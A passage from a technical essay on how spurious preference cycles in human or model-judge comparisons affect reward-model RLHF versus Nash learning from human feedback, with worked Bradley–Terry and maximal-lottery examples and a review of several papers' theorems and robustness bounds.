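As with human raters, the most direct test of a cycle is whether its weakest majority persists in more data. For a model judge, this means finding cyclic triples in one batch of queries, then judging the same triples again in a larger, fresh batch that shows each pair equally often in both orders. Most cycles caused by random error will disappear, but a cycle caused by a mixture of orderings will return.

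This may take many queries. In the example with two orderings, the pair with the weakest majority, 54%, would need about 1,300 queries for a 90% chance of a significant result. Hiring that many raters for one pair would rarely be practical, but a model can answer that many short prompts cheaply.

Gupta and Kumar have released three answers for each pair, which allow a quicker check. If the summaries have a true order, at least one majority in every cycle is wrong. If the errors are also independent, a wrong majority of three is unanimous at most a quarter of the time, so no more than about a quarter of the cycles should be unanimous on all three pairs. A much larger share could mean that the judges repeat their cycles, but position bias could also cause it, so the test would still need new queries with the order of the summaries swapped.

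A cycle that reappears after swapping rules out random error, but it doesn't prove that the model has several orderings. The earlier limit of 2 on the sum P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) also applies to a model that mixes several orderings. If a judge's sum is clearly above 2, neither random error around a single order nor a mixture of orderings can explain the cycle.

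## What a spurious cycle does to a model trained on the comparisons

Developers usually put all the comparisons into a training procedure together rather than examining them one triple at a time. How much harm a spurious cycle does depends on the procedure.

### Reward scores and Nash learning

In RLHF, the usual procedure, the developer first finds the Bradley–Terry scores that make the observed verdicts most likely. The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, a fully trained model would always give the highest-scoring response.

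*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the scores with a game in which two players each choose a mixture of responses, meaning a probability of giving each one. A player's payoff is the probability that a random rater prefers that player's response to the opponent's. The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee a payoff above one half. The developer trains the model to produce a mixture that guarantees one half, which means that no response beats it on average. Voting theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. In practice, Nash learning includes a similar penalty.

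Two theorems of Liu and colleagues describe what these methods can achieve when no pair is tied. Theorem 2.1 is the earlier result that scores can agree with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. Without a cycle, the response that beats all the others gets the highest score, the response that beats all the remaining ones gets the next highest, and so on.

The theorem establishes that suitable scores exist, but a Bradley–Terry fit may not find them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two raters rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. There is no cycle, and C beats both of the others 3 to 2. But A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six, so A gets the highest fitted score.

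The Nash solution is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner (Theorem 3.1). If there is a winner, it beats any mixture that includes other responses, so only the winner can guarantee a win probability of at least one half. If there is no winner, every response loses to some other, so no single response can guarantee one half and the solution has to be a mixture.

### One spurious cycle, two trained models

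In the population from the earlier worked example, raters prefer A to B with probability 0.55, B to C with probability 0.55 and A to C with probability 0.599. Suppose that in a sample with 25 comparisons per pair, A beats B 15 to 10, B beats C 15 to 10, and C beats A 13 to 12.

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores depend only on each response's total wins. The probability of the data is a product with one factor for each comparison, the winner's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Each response's weight therefore appears in the numerator once for each of its wins, while the denominators are the same whoever won. Here A has 27 wins, B has 25 and C has 23, so the scores rank the responses correctly. The gap between neighbouring scores is 0.107, about half the true gap of 0.201, and the fitted preference for A over C is 0.553.

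The Nash solution is a mixture that breaks even against each response. Against A, it loses ground when it gives B and gains when it gives C. These effects cancel if B's weight times the A–B margin equals C's weight times the C–A margin. The same condition for the other responses makes each weight proportional to the margin between the other two responses. The margins are 0.10 for A–B, 0.10 for B–C and 0.02 for C–A, so the mixture is 5/11 A, 1/11 B and 5/11 C. The worst response, C, appears as often as the best, A, and five times as often as B.

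A second sample with the same win totals shows where the two methods differ.

| Sample | A against B | B against C | A against C | Total wins (A, B, C) | Highest score | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a cycle | 15–10 | 15–10 | 12–13 | 27, 25, 23 | A | 45% A, 9% B, 45% C |
| Without a cycle | 13–12 | 13–12 | 14–11 | 27, 25, 23 | A | 100% A |

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the two samples are equally strong evidence about the quality of the responses, because the win totals contain all the information in the data about the weights. The scores are the same for both samples, but the Nash solution changes because of the cycle, which is only noise under this model.

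The penalty makes both results less extreme. Suppose the model starts by giving the three responses equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. For the sample with the cycle, reward training ends at about 68% A, 23% B and 8% C, and Nash learning at about 43% A, 29% B and 28% C. With a penalty this strong, the Nash solution also favours the responses in their true order. The same weight can penalise the two methods differently, because scores and preference probabilities are on different scales.

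### The argument for Nash learning

Liu and colleagues' argument for Nash learning over reward scores has these premises:

- A training method should represent the preferences of the majority on every pair.
- Scores cannot do this if the majorities contain a cycle.
- When there are many responses, a cycle is almost certain and a Condorcet winner is unlikely.
- Without a Condorcet winner, Nash learning produces a mixture, whereas fully optimised reward training settles on one response.
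- A mixture is better, because giving only one response suppresses minority preferences.

They add that developers stop training before it converges, so in practice reward training narrows a model's answers only partially.

The claims about what scores and Nash solutions can do follow from the two theorems. The claim that cycles are almost certain applies to a finite panel, not to the Luce population the panel comes from.

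If the panel is a sample of users, another result from Liu and colleagues, Theorem 3.4, counts against the conclusion. They prove that when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, fully optimised reward training and Nash learning give the same single response, the Condorcet winner. With accurate population preferences, Nash learning would therefore be no more diverse than reward training in the model they use to predict diversity. In the worked example, it would always give A, even though 45% of raters prefer B to A. The mixture appears only because the sample is small, and it does little for the people who prefer B.

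Fitted scores can therefore be the better estimate when a cycle is spurious, and their advantage isn't limited to samples with cycles. With 25 comparisons per pair from this population, the fitted scores rank A first about 69% of the time, according to a normal approximation. The Nash solution gives A about 63% of the time, averaged over all samples.

### If the cycle is real

Suppose that the sample shares are exactly right, so that 52% of the population prefers C to A. The scores then put that pair in the wrong order, and more data won't correct them. A model that always gives A loses to C, but its win rate is only 0.02 below one half.

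The damage is greater in Condorcet's population, where a third of the people hold each of the three rankings. The fitted scores are all equal, which implies that every pair is tied, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In a finite sample, one response will usually come out slightly ahead on total wins, and a fully optimised model will give it every time, even though two thirds of people prefer a particular alternative. The Nash solution gives each response a third of the time and breaks even against all of them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues against choosing the response with the highest score because a model that always gives one response cannot reflect a lack of consensus.

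But a Nash mixture doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the mixture for a population that holds Condorcet's three rankings in unequal shares. When there is a cycle, each response's weight is twice the amount by which the majority between the other two exceeds 50%. Suppose 48% rank the responses A, B, C, 26% B, C, A and 26% C, A, B. The mixture is then 48% A, 4% B and 48% C. B and C are each the first choice of 26% of people, yet C appears twelve times as often as B.

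Liu and colleagues give a starker example, in which four responses form a cycle and one of them gets no weight, although two thirds of people prefer it to one of the responses in the mixture. The researchers say such cases need better methods.

Pásztor and colleagues also object that random answers are undesirable where users expect consistency. Their alternative produces an answer and then a revision. It chooses the first answer to make its worst defeat as narrow as possible, then chooses a revision that beats it. In the worked example, the first answer is A, which loses only to C, by 13 to 12, so the revision is C. A slight majority will prefer the revision if the cycle is real, but if the cycle is spurious, the revision replaces the best response with the worst.

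### How much a wrong mixture can cost

A small error in the estimates can change the Nash solution greatly. If one rater in the worked example had preferred A to C instead of C to A, the solution would have been 100% A instead of 45% A, 9% B and 45% C. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that the solution can be sensitive even when no majority reverses. In the same example, if A had beaten B by 14 to 11 instead of 15 to 10, C's share would have fallen from 45% to 33%.

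The quality of the solution is much more stable than its composition. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, credit this observation to Dudík and colleagues. To prove a simple version, let ε be the largest error in any estimated preference. Under the estimates, the mixture beats or ties every response, so its estimated chance of winning against each one is at least 1/2. Its true chance against any response is a weighted average of true preferences, each within ε of its estimate, so that chance is at least 1/2 − ε.

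In the worked example, the largest error is on C against A, where the sample share is 0.52 and the true preference is 0.401, so the bound is 0.119. The actual loss is smaller, at 0.05, because raters would prefer A to the mixture 55% of the time. A model that always gave B would do equally badly, so this spurious cycle does about as much harm as an ordinary sampling error that swaps A and B.

The bound also limits the damage when there are many responses. With 1,000 comparisons on each pair, Hoeffding's inequality keeps all the errors among three responses below 0.05 with 95% probability. For 100 responses, which form 4,950 pairs, it keeps them below 0.08 with the same probability. Even if a cycle is almost certain among that many responses, a Nash mixture based on the data would then lose to any response by less than 0.08. Reward scores have no such guarantee unless Bradley–Terry is approximately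 right. In the example with five raters, the highest-scoring response loses to C by 60% to 40% even if the shares are exact.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, take the sampling error into account during training. They criticise standard Nash learning for treating estimated preferences as the truth, which can lead it to rely on margins too small to distinguish from noise. Their method considers every set of preferences within a chosen distance of the estimates and looks for the mixture with the best worst-case result. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the pairs.)

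For 25 comparisons per pair, a standard 95% confidence region has a radius of about 0.16 on the scale Ahmed and colleagues use, and even a radius of 0.001 would include preferences with no cycle. Applied to the worked example without a penalty, the worst-case rule gives roughly 45% A, 27% B and 27% C. This cuts C's share substantially but doesn't recover A as the sole answer, and raters would still prefer A to the mixture 54% of the time. The exact problem is hard to solve for larger sets, so Ahmed and colleagues train on an approximation. On a summarisation task, language-model judges preferred this method to standard Nash learning in five of six configurations, but Ahmed and colleagues say the experiments do not verify the theoretical guarantee.

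### When errors leave every majority intact

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study the Nash game when the payoff is a function of the preference instead of the preference itself. They prove that the solution is still the Condorcet winner, whenever there is one, if and only if the function gives every preference below one half a lower payoff than a tie, and every preference above one half at least as high a payoff as a tie.

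Shi and colleagues apply this to estimation error by treating an estimated preference as a distorted version of the true one. If every estimated majority favors the same response as the true majority, Nash learning will find the population's Condorcet winner, however inaccurate the margins are. They say that this "strongly highlights the robustness" of the approach.

A spurious cycle always violates the result's condition, because at least one of its majorities must be wrong, so the result doesn't apply to a model trained on one. A sample that gives the wrong order without a cycle also violates the condition. In the worked example, avoiding both problems 95% of the time takes about 380 comparisons per pair.

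The condition is stricter than necessary, though. Only the majorities between A and the other responses have to be right for the solution to be A, which takes about 270 comparisons per pair for the same 95%. If A beats B, C and D in the sample, the Nash solution is A even if those three form a spurious cycle. More generally, Liu and colleagues show that if no pair is tied, the responses divide into ranked groups, each a single response or a cycle, and every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one. The Nash solution uses only the top group, so spurious cycles in lower groups don't affect it.

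### When reward training follows the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, start from a puzzle. Fitted reward scores can contradict the majority even when there is no cycle, as in the example with five raters, yet reward training works well in practice. Their explanation is that developers usually collect only one verdict on each pair. A response's total wins are then the same as the number of responses it beats. If the verdicts form an order, each response beats everything below it, so the scores reproduce that order. If one response beats all the others, it gets the highest score. (With verdicts this one-sided, the best-fitting gap between a winner and the rest is infinite, so a developer has to limit the scores in some way.)

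This shows only that the scores agree with the data, which may be wrong. When each pair has only one verdict, the "majority" is one rater's opinion. In the worked example, single verdicts give a wrong order more than half the time, and reward training reproduces that order. When the three verdicts form a cycle, reward training gives all three responses the same score, which is sensible because the data favour none of them.

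Xiao and colleagues assume that different raters may judge different pairs of responses to the same prompt, and that even one rater's judgments may form a cycle. They cite a description of RLHF in which labelers ranked four to nine responses. If only one labeler judged a prompt and ranked all of its responses, the data for that prompt could not contain a cycle.

For data with several verdicts per pair, they suggest replacing the verdicts with a single majority label before fitting the scores. The scores then rank responses by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule), which always puts a Condorcet winner first. This corrects the result in the five-rater example. But in the worked example with the spurious cycle, each response beats one other, so all three get equal scores and the useful evidence in the 27 wins for A against 23 for C is lost. Majority labels help when Bradley–Terry fails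 and the majorities are reliable, but the original verdicts are better when Bradley–Terry holds and the majorities are close.

### A case for Nash learning that does not depend on cycles

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, defend Nash learning on other grounds. They assume that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1, and that each user's verdicts follow a separate Bradley–Terry model based on those values. They aim to maximise the average value to users rather than match majorities. They measure a method by its distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst possible population.

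The distortion depends on a number β that describes how decisively users choose. At β = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 will prefer the first 99.3% of the time. Without a penalty, Nash learning has a distortion of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. It therefore achieves at least 39% of the best possible average in any population. No method that sees only one comparison from each user can guarantee more when there are many responses. The guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove for reward scores is the square of this distortion, which means at least 16% of the best average. They also show that the true worst case for scores is worse than for Nash learning. If the model has to stay close to its original behaviour, the worst case for reward training can grow exponentially with β, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same.

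This argument requires users to differ in what they value, but it doesn't require any cycles, so it holds even if the cycles in a sample are spurious. The bounds concern the whole population's preferences, and sampling adds a separate error that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. If all users assign the same values, the population follows Bradley–Terry, and with enough data both methods choose the best response. The bounds also describe the worst possible population, such as one where a small minority cares intensely about a response that means little to everyone else. How far reward training falls short for real users depends on how much their values differ, which can't be measured by counting the cycles in a sample.
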